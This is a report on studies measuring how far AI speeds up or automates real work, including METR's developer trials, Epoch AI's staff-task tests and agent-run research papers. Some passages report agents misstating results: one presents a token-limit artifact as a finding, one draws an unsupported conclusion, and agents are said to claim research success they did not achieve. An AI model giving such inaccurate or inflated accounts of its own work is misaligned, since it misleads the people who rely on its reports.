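Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) uses harder tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on it, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. These scores are weighted averages over the rubric, and a patch that clears every blocker can still lose points for style, so the share of patches that clear every blocker must be at least as high as the score.

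There is no human score to compare these with, but humans might score well below 100%, given METR's 68% for merged human patches. The standard may even be higher than the projects' own, since the reference solution differs from the merged pull request in 80% of the tasks, partly because reviewers kept finding overlooked edge cases. Epoch AI says on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page that there isn't enough information to give a verdict on the previous version.

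One of the original tasks asks for a helper function that prints warnings. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the helper for the first line and printed the others directly. The output is identical, but the code could go wrong if someone later changed the helper, so the patch scored zero. A maintainer could have pointed this out in one sentence.

### Would a reviewer's feedback close the gap?

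METR warns against treating its results as a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after review. METR thinks better prompts and more effort to get good work out of the agents could fix many of the problems.

Prompting agents to meet a project's standards may not be enough. In the August study, METR told the agent to run the projects' formatting checks, but three of the four patches that passed the tests still had formatting or typing errors. FrontierCode's prompts include each project's guidelines for tests and style. METR's prompt didn't explicitly ask for project documentation, though, so it's a little unfair to count missing documentation as a failure of ability.

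GitHub records give some evidence that feedback helps. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were more likely to succeed when reviewers engaged with them, especially when concrete comments led to targeted revisions. More rounds of revision didn't help much by themselves. But reviewers probably spend their time on pull requests that already look promising, so the link doesn't prove that feedback caused the success. Many pull requests never get this engagement. Ehsani and colleagues (2026), as summarized in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), found that one of the main reasons for rejection was that reviewers abandoned the pull request.

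Acceptance rates on GitHub are much higher than in METR's study. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports rates of 82.1% for documentation, 66.1% for new features and 55.4% for performance improvements. Feedback may explain part of the difference, but people also choose which jobs to give an agent, and some projects have lower standards than scikit-learn.

Maintainers make mistakes too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged patches in which agents claimed to make software faster. Nine of them either produced no significant speedup or made the software slower. Merging is a better standard than passing tests, but it doesn't guarantee that the code works, and projects sometimes have to revert merged changes.

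Giving feedback also takes up time that the agent is supposed to save. If a patch needs three ten-minute rounds of review, the maintainer still saves 48 minutes on a job that would otherwise take 78 minutes, the average in METR's August study, but loses ten minutes on a 20-minute job, the shortest in the study.

An AI reviewer could take over some of this work, as the critic agent did in the Remote Labor Index, but its comments would need to be good. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites research on 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, an AI code reviewer, in which developers rejected 56.3% of the comments. Some rejected comments were wrong, and others were redundant or went against the project's usual practice. An agent that acted on every comment would make many unwanted changes, so a person would still have to sort through the comments.

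## METR's randomized trial of developers working with AI tools

GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and METR's maintainer reviews all judged work that AI had done alone. In early 2025, METR instead timed experienced programmers doing their normal work with and without AI tools. The programmers took longer with the tools but believed they had been faster. That result applies to the tools available then. METR now thinks AI probably speeds developers up, although it hasn't managed to measure reliably by how much.

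### Real tasks and a coin flip

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 developers who contributed regularly to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

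Each developer listed real issues they wanted to resolve and tried to split up any that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on that task.

Defining the tasks in advance avoids a problem in some earlier studies, which counted lines of code or pull requests. Those counts can rise without any more work getting done, for example if AI writes wordier code or a developer splits one change into three.

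On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, developers could use any tools they liked, or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they couldn't use generative AI. They usually recorded their screens, sent the finished code for the project's normal review, and reported how long they had worked before and after the review. The reported totals therefore included time spent on documentation, tests and style fixes, which automated grading tends to miss. Developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it prohibited, and the tasks took two hours each on average.

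### From minutes to a percentage

METR wanted to know the percentage by which AI changed the time a task took. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 minutes with it, the change is 119/100 − 1, or +19%. A negative figure means AI saved time.

But nobody did the same task twice, and the tasks in one group might happen to be harder. Becker and colleagues therefore used the developers' forecasts to adjust for difficulty:

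log *T* = *α* + *βA* + *δ* log *F* + *ε*

Here *T* is the time the task took, and *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. *A* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. The constants *α* and *δ* describe how forecasts relate to actual times, and *ε* is the unexplained variation. The effect of AI is *β*, and the percentage change in task time is e^*β* − 1, so a *β* of 0.174 means a 19% increase.

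Suppose a developer spends 143 minutes on a task with AI and 60 minutes on another without it. AI seems to have more than doubled the time. But if the forecasts without AI were 120 minutes for the first task and 60 for the second, the developer expected the first to take twice as long anyway. Measured against the forecasts, the times are 143/120 = 1.19 and 60/60 = 1, so AI added 19%. (This assumes that actual times rise in proportion to forecasts, which means *δ* is 1. The regression estimates *δ* from the data.)

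### A slowdown that felt like a speedup

Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they estimated that it had saved them 20%.

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the average developer expected to need 76 minutes with AI but needed 119. A developer who spent 119 minutes and believed that AI had saved 20% must have thought the task would take 149 minutes without AI, about 50% more than the actual 100.

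Outside experts were even further off. METR described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists and offered to pay them for accurate predictions. On average, the economists predicted a 39% time saving and the machine learning specialists 38%.

The evidence that developers misjudged AI's effect is much stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. The estimated slowdown is about two standard errors from zero, and if AI had no effect, chance would produce an estimate at least that far from zero about 3% of the time. The estimate is about five standard errors from the 20% time saving that developers believed AI had given them. METR (2025) considered emphasizing the gap between expectations and results rather than whether AI had made developers faster or slower.

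The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, and they had some idea of where AI would help. On tasks where they forecast a time saving of at least a third, AI didn't slow them down, and the less they expected from it, the more it slowed them. Developers who had used AI only on the tasks where they expected it to help most might have avoided most of the slowdown.

### Where the time went

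Becker and colleagues labeled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds and analyzed the 84 hours that passed their quality checks. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent some time writing prompts, about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and 4% waiting for it. They were also idle somewhat more often.

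Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and all said they had to modify AI-written code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI before discarding everything and writing the code by hand.

Domenic Denicola, the only active maintainer of jsdom, which recreates much of a web browser in JavaScript, has described taking part in the trial. Denicola did 19 tasks on weekends in March and April 2025, nine of them with AI. One was to write a large number of tests. The models did not follow conventions used in neighboring files, such as linking each test to the bug it covered. After many corrections to the prompt, the agent would write three or four correct tests in a row and then make mistakes, so Denicola had to restart it. The task took 4 hours 20 minutes instead of the expected hour.

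Denicola also found having an agent write repetitive tests more fun than writing them by hand, which may be one reason developers thought AI made them faster. On the tasks without AI, Denicola coded without distractions, knowing that METR was recording the screen.

### Explanations for the slowdown

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

- Developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have kept using it when it wasn't helping.
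- They knew their projects very well. AI slowed them more on familiar kinds of work, while one developer using an unfamiliar feature of the version-control program Git thought AI had saved three hours.
- The projects were large and complicated, and developers reported that AI sometimes edited unrelated parts of the code.
- The AI's output was unreliable.
- The models lacked unwritten knowledge, such as why a strange-looking line has to stay so that older software keeps working.

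METR found evidence against six other explanations for the slowdown. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI still slowed down by 24%, so an unfamiliar editor probably wasn't the cause. Cheating was rare. AI appeared in only three of 54 recordings where METR had forbidden it. Abandoned tasks are an unlikely explanation because developers who finished every task they had committed to slowed down by 21%. The result also didn't depend on self-reported times, since the recordings showed a slowdown of 25% and the reports for the same tasks showed 24%. Other statistical methods also produced a slowdown, and most of the models were among the best available at the time.

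The remaining ten explanations are unresolved. Developers may have overused AI because they were in a study about it, or accepted a slower pace because the work felt easier, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. They may also have done more than the task required. With AI, they wrote 47% more code for each hour a task was forecast to take, though this difference could easily be due to chance. If the extra code was useful, comparing times alone understates AI's benefit. But developers who said AI had expanded their tasks slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if extra work explained the slowdown.

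Becker and colleagues call this whole analysis speculative, because splitting 246 tasks into subgroups leaves few tasks in each.

### Objections to the 2025 result

Sixteen developers is a small sample, although each did about 15 tasks and three quarters of the developers were slower with AI. Ben Recht (2025), a computer scientist, objected to treating the tasks as separate units. The usual analysis of a randomized trial assumes that treating one unit doesn't affect another. That may be nearly true of patients in a drug trial, but here each developer did many tasks, so something learned with AI on Monday could speed up a task without AI on Tuesday. The result therefore relies more heavily on the regression model.

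Becker and colleagues partly answer this. They got similar intervals when they allowed for similarities between one developer's tasks, and somewhat wider ones when they resampled whole developers. Neither check rules out the possibility that one task affected another. Developers also chose the order of their tasks, so they may have done the ones without AI when they had more energy. The interval's lower limit is a slowdown of only 2%, so a modest bias of this kind could make the slowdown indistinguishable from zero. Only a very large bias could hide the 20% time saving that developers thought they had made.

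Another common objection was that the developers lacked practice. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI tools, also raised it. Nearly all the developers had used chatbots, but only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among those who had, and no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use. The one developer with more than 50 hours seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, told METR that they had actually had over 100 hours of experience. With both counted, the effect among experienced users is about zero. Two people are too few to show what long practice does, but Denicola, who was new to coding agents, doubted that inexperience was a major cause of the slowdown.

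The developers knew these projects unusually well, and the projects were unusually demanding, as Becker and colleagues acknowledge. They warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might help a lot. METR also found that contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same issues, which suggests that AI could help newcomers more because they have far more time to save.

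Finally, the AI-allowed tasks were a little harder. Developers had forecast that these tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the other group. A difference of this size can easily happen by chance, but it inflates the slowdown in the raw averages, which is 34%. The published figure of 19% corrects for the imbalance. Dividing 1.34 by 116/106 gives 1.22, so the imbalance accounts for most of the gap between the two figures. The rest probably arises because a regression on logarithms gives less weight to a few very long tasks.

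### The follow-up in late 2025

The tools changed during the trial. Ruben Bloom, who took part as a developer of the website LessWrong, wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that later models needed far less guidance than those available in February 2025. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, when more developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

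Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, describe what happened. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, many from smaller and newer projects. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The basic design was the same, but the pay was $50 an hour instead of $150. METR (2026) gives separate estimates for the returning and new developers:

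| Period | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 original | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025 | 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025 | 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither estimate alone establishes a speedup. The change among the returning developers is more convincing. If the effect of AI had stayed the same, the estimates for early and late 2025 would differ this much only about 2% of the time. That calculation compares ten returning developers with all 16 original ones, so some of the change could come from which developers returned.

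Some people presented the new results as proof of an 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objected that METR had not claimed this and considered its data too compromised to give a reliable answer. The 18% figure also applies only to the ten returning developers.

METR's main concern was that more and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. The lower pay probably made this worse. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

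### How these choices hide a speedup

In a hypothetical example, developers A and B each have ten tasks that would take 100 minutes each without AI. AI makes no difference to six of A's tasks but cuts the other four to 25 minutes each, so A's average falls to 70 minutes, a saving of 30%. B has reorganized all their work around agents and needs 40 minutes per task, a saving of 60%. Across both developers, AI saves 45%.

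B stays out of the study because B would have to do about half the tasks without AI. A joins but withholds three of the four tasks where AI helps most, since each would take 75 minutes longer if it were randomly assigned to be done without AI. A's other seven tasks average (6 × 100 + 25)/7 ≈ 89 minutes with AI.

| Tasks in the study | Time saved with AI |
|---|---|
| All 20 tasks | 45% |
| A's ten tasks, after B refuses to join | 30% |
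| Seven of A's tasks, after A withholds three | 11% |

Random assignment can't correct for these losses because they happen before tasks are assigned. The study still compares A's seven tasks fairly, and 11% is the correct answer for them, but it provides little evidence about A's other work and none about B's.

Dropping tasks after the coin flip makes the comparison itself unfair. If developers abandon the hardest tasks when they can't use AI, the tasks they finish without it are easier on average, and AI looks slower than it is. Some developers in the follow-up were less likely to finish tasks without AI, and one finished none of them.

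Time was also hard to record accurately because some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, and it wasn't clear how to count those minutes. METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds on the benefit to these developers, though it says the refusals and withheld tasks seem to involve only a minority of developers and tasks.

### Differences between tasks and developers

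TFD (2026), an outside analyst, looked for signs of the missing speedup in METR's published data. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* found that AI reduced the time developers took by 6% across the whole sample. Combining METR's two intervals gives a range for that figure of roughly 16% less time to 5% more.

TFD reports that AI saved 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The saving also varied between developers, with the highest estimated at 25%. These differences are in the direction that METR's explanation requires, but TFD doesn't give their margins of error. The one-hour cutoff was also chosen after some experimenting, partly because it produced a larger difference.

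To see how much selection might matter, TFD assumed that half the tasks and half the developers were missing from the sample. It also assumed that the missing tasks would get the same extra benefit as the one-hour group, and that the missing developers would resemble the most successful one in the sample. These assumptions raise the overall time saving to about 20%. TFD chose them to favor a large speedup and doesn't offer 20% as a best guess.

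Even so, 20% isn't an upper limit, because data from developers who agreed to work without AI can't establish how much it helps those who refused. The developer who avoided tasks that took two hours with AI and 20 hours without it described a 90% time saving, far more than TFD assumed for the missing work.

### METR's estimates since then

METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same model-training program. People using Fable 5 matched the eight-hour Opus 4.6 result after about 4.4 hours, making them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot used a single task with an easily measured result. Because it compares two models, it doesn't measure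 how much either one helps compared with no AI.

For that comparison, METR has had to rely on weaker methods. In February 2026, METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Claude Code. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work, and METR divided this by the time the staff spent. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5x to 13x.

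These figures are closer to an upper bound on overall productivity gains than an estimate of them. People use Claude Code where they expect it to help, and sometimes for work they would otherwise have skipped. The judge also tended to overestimate how long the work would take by hand. Someone who codes four times as fast for half of an eight-hour day and spends the other half in meetings does 4 × 4 + 4 = 20 hours' worth of work, 2.5 times the usual amount.

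The staff member with the highest figure ran an average of more than two agents at once. Developers in the 2025 trial mostly worked on one task at a time, so trials like it may understate what AI can do for people who run agents in parallel. Denicola made a similar point and would now start all nine of the AI-allowed tasks at once, then review one agent's code while the others worked.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. It asked separately about speed and value, because someone can use AI to build an elaborate dashboard quickly without the dashboard being worth much. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median reported increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question.

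The 2025 trial is a good reason to distrust self-reported speedups. Its developers thought they were working 1.25 times as fast when they were working 0.84 times as fast. If the survey's respondents overestimated by the same factor, a reported threefold speedup would actually be about twofold, though nobody knows whether the bias has stayed the same. The median respondent also said AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the trial was underway. METR staff, who knew about the trial developers' overestimate, reported the smallest gains of any group. About 2% of the people METR emailed took the survey, and enthusiastic users may have been more likely to reply.

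Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated how much AI increases a researcher's output, using Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives an increase of 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. But AI may write wordier code. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Adjusting for this lowers the estimate to about 2 times. Kwa settled on roughly 2.5, but others at METR disagree.

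METR's most recent work inside a company instead measures how quickly models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

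Based on the evidence from 2026, AI tools are much more likely to speed developers up than slow them down, at least when developers can choose when to use them. A twofold gain is plausible for heavy users, but the evidence for it comes from self-reports, an AI judge's estimates and counts of code. METR has no reliable comparison between working with current tools and working without AI.

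## Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own staff's work

In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried to hand over parts of his own job to AI, whereas METR's trials timed people who used AI as an assistant. Ho thinks benchmark makers have mostly been "searching under the streetlight", because they need tasks that they can grade quickly and often. He suggested giving up some rigor for more realism. His method is to take tasks that people at Epoch regularly do, let an AI try them, and ask whether you would actually use the result.

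### Three tasks from a researcher's job

Ho picked three tasks that he expected to be fairly hard for AI. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, so more patient prompting might have produced better results.

The first was to rebuild the website for GATE, Epoch's economic model of automation, which has more than forty adjustable parameters. Claude Code could use the paper about the model, the original site, and a list of the graphs and parameter ranges. It quickly made a working site with the wrong numbers. World economic growth started at 5% to 6% a year with little automation, fell to 3% as automation increased, then returned to 5% to 6% around full automation. Ho points out that even economists who doubt AI will cause explosive growth should find that dip odd. The site also had no way to compare two sets of parameters.

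Next, Claude Opus 4.5 had to write an article about how well forecasters had predicted AI progress in 2025. Ho gave it the survey questions, the results and links to earlier articles. The first draft had no graphs or links and skipped some of the questions. It also gave no evidence for its explanation of why forecasters had underestimated progress on a cybersecurity benchmark. Ho's colleagues usually comment on his own drafts, so he gave Claude about forty comments over two rounds. Claude added the graphs and links but made new mistakes, and Ho decided he would rather write the article from scratch.

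The last task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to Substack, a newsletter platform, which takes Ho about two hours. Claude, working in a browser, couldn't copy the whole text at once and ended up reading the document one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, copied the main text to Substack but invented footnotes and left some out. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled post to more than ten thousand subscribers.

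The AI tools did worst on the task that needs the least expertise. Ho connects this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often find easy what people find hard, and the reverse. He then forecast when an AI would succeed on its first try:

| Task | Chance by the end of 2026 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the GATE website | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write the article, with two rounds of comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
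| Publish the article | 10% | Mid-2028 |

For the website, Ho started from METR's time horizon, which was then about six hours for the best models. Two doublings in a year would bring it to about 24 hours, or three eight-hour working days, and he guessed that the job would take a person several days. His forecast was much lower than the closer-to-even odds this alone might suggest, because the economic model is numerically unstable and some of its bugs might appear only after many people had tried the site. For the article, he had no trend to extrapolate and called his method "vibes-based forecasting".

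Ho doesn't expect to lose his job in 2029, even if all three forecasts come true. If Claude could write better podcast questions than Epoch's staff, for example, the staff would still have to understand the guest's answers and ask good follow-ups. He thinks work can shift in this way for a surprisingly long time, and that people who reduce a job to a list of tasks will predict its automation too early.

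### Eleven tasks with a new employee's briefing

Epoch tried again in October on a larger scale, in a project called the Epoch Automation Reports. Mantell and Stewart write that six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model got about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

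This is much closer to office work than GDPval, where the model starts with nearly everything it needs. It is also less forgiving than Ho's article task, because here nobody commented on a draft.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting an average of 65% of Epoch's requirements for staff work. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because they may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. A model can also meet most of the requirements on every task without finishing any task. This seems to have happened here, since Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected each piece of work or asked for changes if an employee had submitted it.

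The best models were good at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. They did worse when they had to pick up a pattern from examples or use broader judgment. In research design, they could suggest promising directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

Hong and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why AI has had less economic impact than people would expect from its benchmark scores. An output that meets 65% of the requirements can be useful, but a person still has to find and fix each mistake. When AI meets all the requirements, the person can hand the task over completely. This is partly right, but the change is less sudden than it implies, because people can also save time with imperfect work if they can repair it quickly, as METR found might be possible for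 some of its rejected patches. A rubric score doesn't measure how long the repairs would take, and Ho's experience with the article shows that they can take longer than starting again.

### A token limit mistaken for a finding

One of the failures came from a pilot experiment, a small trial run meant to find problems before the full study. GPT-6 Astra had to run one on other AI models, but it set too low a limit on the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) each model could use, so in 22% of the runs the model being tested couldn't return an answer.

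This mistake is easy to make and to fix. An experienced researcher who saw so many blanks would probably check the limit, raise it and rerun the test. GPT-6 Astra instead presented the blanks as a key finding about the models' abilities.

In a made-up example, two models would each get 80% of the questions right if they could finish, but one reasons at greater length. The limit cuts off 10% of the brief model's runs and 34% of the other's, or 22% overall. If the lost runs are a random sample and count as wrong answers, the scores fall to 72% and 53%. The report would then present the brief model as far more capable, when it only writes less. A program that checked only whether the code ran and the arithmetic was right could miss this error.

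The other failure, on a graphic design task, is easier to see. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of the house style, but Fable produced a cluttered graph with too much information to take in. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. Copying a style from finished charts is hard partly because they don't show what the designer left out. An editor could probably have improved Fable's graph a lot by telling it to cut half the content, but the test didn't allow for such feedback.

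### The task that Epoch removed

Epoch also had a simpler chart-making task, but dropped it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. This change in how an employer works is stronger evidence of automation than any score.

Dropping the task also lowers the models' average score a little. If Epoch had kept it as a twelfth task, with equal weight and a score of 100%, the leaders' average would have been about 68% instead of 65%. The effect would grow if Epoch kept removing tasks as models mastered them. The score could then stay at 65% for years while AI took over more of the work. Mazeika and colleagues avoided this problem in the Remote Labor Index by never removing a project just because a model had completed it. Epoch's test is therefore better for finding what AI still can't do at the institute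 than for measuring how fast the institute is automating.

Epoch AI published another round of tests on 17 November, according to its *Our latest work*. Hong tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, and none met the standard for employees. Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmarks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in the 11 November issue of *The Epoch Brief* that this is higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. The newer models could still have improved a good deal since October, because a model that meets 66% of the requirements and one that meets 95% both fall short.

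### Two research questions for agents to answer alone

Epoch's research tasks were fairly small parts of a project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main question of a whole paper. They used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The people who had spent months on each question graded the results.

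Ordinary peer review would have been a simpler but unreliable way to judge AI-written papers. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the ones that are accepted.

One question was whether researchers can control a language model's personality traits by adjusting its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other concerned TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design a method for detecting when TabPFN becomes less accurate on new data, and the method had to work without the right answers for that data.

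Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both questions in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. For each paper it had six days, $3,000 of model use and credits for renting graphics processors. It could start other agents, including one that reviewed drafts as a conference referee would.

The agents did all the engineering except for fixing one bug in OpenClaw, which needed a person. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the runs, nine of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve, which proved too pessimistic.

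The research was much worse. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper got a 2 and the TabPFN paper a 1, both clear rejections. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have disqualified them before review.

Kirgis and colleagues used the agents' logs to trace what went wrong. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, after small tests on artificial changes to the data. It had about 110 hours left before the original deadline but never tried a new approach. Instead, it wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside TabPFN couldn't provide a better alarm. Viet Nguyen, who led the original study, called that "a huge leap", since a few failed signals can't rule out all the others. GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment contains a similar mistake. In both cases, the agent mistook a weakness of its own test for a fact about what it was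 testing.

The other agent planned to explore for 42 hours and try three methods. It saw some positive results from the first method, dropped the other two and settled on a direction after five hours.

Over about 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own AI referee never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but the useful response would have been to discard the paper and start again. They had the money to do so, since each finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent. A critic agent did improve the work in the Remote Labor Index, where it could point to a fault in a drawing that the first agent could repair.

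Some of the agents' work was useful. Both experts thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones. Earlier research had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general. The personality agent found that training a model only on the style of those answers didn't have that effect, which surprised its reviewer.

### Would other graders have been kinder?

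The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in their own way. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, noted in an aside that it "basically misses the point of our paper". That complaint is natural from a rival author but may be unfair, because an agent could answer the question well without making the same point. Several core members of the team also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence.

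Still, bias is unlikely to explain the rejections. The agents' own AI referee, which had no competing paper, also rejected their work, though usually by a smaller margin. Any reader can also check Nguyen's main criticism, since it rests on logic and the team published the reviews.

The scaffold doesn't seem to be the main problem either. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent improved on the first attempt by finding data with real-world changes, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left for testing its best idea or writing the paper. Like the first attempt, it made no new contribution. The team couldn't test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research.

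Another Epoch test measures how well an invention works, so it doesn't depend on graders' opinions. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best effort achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Inventing a method is a different task from writing a paper, but this shortfall makes it less likely that hostile reviewers fully explain the earlier result. The subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", is also a warning against relying on an agent's own summary of its research.

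### Eleven tasks from one employer

AI failed all 11 tasks in Epoch's test, but the sample is so small that, by the Wilson formula used earlier, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%. Even that figure assumes the tasks are a random sample of the institute's work, and they aren't. All five areas involve research, data or design, so the results don't show whether AI could do Epoch's bookkeeping or recruit its staff, and they are even weaker evidence about work at a hospital or a law firm.

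Graders who run experiments for a living will recognize a bad token limit that an outsider might miss. But graders used to their employer's house style may also mark down a chart that another employer would publish, and may be able to guess that an AI made it. The bad token limit is the more convincing of the two failures because it would ruin the experiment at any institute.

The models also had only as much context as a new employee but had to meet the standard for established staff. METR's contractors were far slower than its maintainers on the same issues, so people find this hard too. Unlike a new employee, the models could not ask a colleague which spreadsheet was current.

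Perhaps the test's biggest weakness is that it allowed the models only one attempt. If the standard is work that nobody would reject or revise, many first drafts by Epoch's own staff would presumably fail too. Maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of human patches that their projects had already merged, and a similar check of staff work at Epoch would show how far the models fall below it. Ho did let an AI revise its work, but the article still wasn't good enough after forty comments. He used Claude Opus 4.5, and a newer model might make much better use of the same comments.

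## What records of software output and freelance hiring show

The tests of AI on paid work cover a few hundred projects or a few dozen people at a time, while records of actual work cover far more. GitHub logs code changes and releases, app stores count downloads, and freelance platforms record every contract. If AI is doing or speeding up a lot of work, these numbers should change. But nobody decided at random who would use AI, so it's harder to tell what AI caused.

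### Much more code, somewhat more software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks more than 100,000 GitHub developers who started using one of three kinds of AI tool. Autocomplete, from 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Supervised agents, from 2025, edit files while the developer watches. Autonomous agents, also from 2025, work on an assigned task and submit a pull request.

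The researchers used public records and Microsoft's usage data to find the date each developer started using a tool. They compared each developer with a similarly active one who had submitted a pull request on the same date a year earlier. Using the previous year avoids filling the comparison group with people who use AI without leaving a public trace. The table gives the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of code changes, and a release is a numbered version for users.

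| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +11% | +10% |
| Supervised agents | +741% | +109% | +65% | +20% |
| Autonomous agents | +658% | +34% | +72% | not counted |
| Sum | +1,628% | +179% | +148% | +30% |

The headline results, about 180% more commits and 30% more releases, are the sums in the last row. They add up effects measured in different groups of developers, with autocomplete users from 2022 and agent users from 2025, so no single group showed the full increase. Autonomous agents have no release figure because they can't publish releases themselves.

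People often start using a new tool just as they enter a busy period, which could make any tool look effective. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on two products without AI. A GitHub Pro subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Developers who started using Docker, a program for packaging software, made 23% more commits, though some of that may be a real benefit of Docker. The 109% increase for supervised agents is far too large for this timing to explain.

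The release figure is less reliable. The method divides by each developer's earlier output, so it excludes the majority of developers, who had published no releases in the 11 weeks before adoption. It misses people whom AI helped to publish for the first time. The gain also varies by tool. Releases rose 29% among Claude Code users but only 0.2% among Codex users, whose commits rose 94%.

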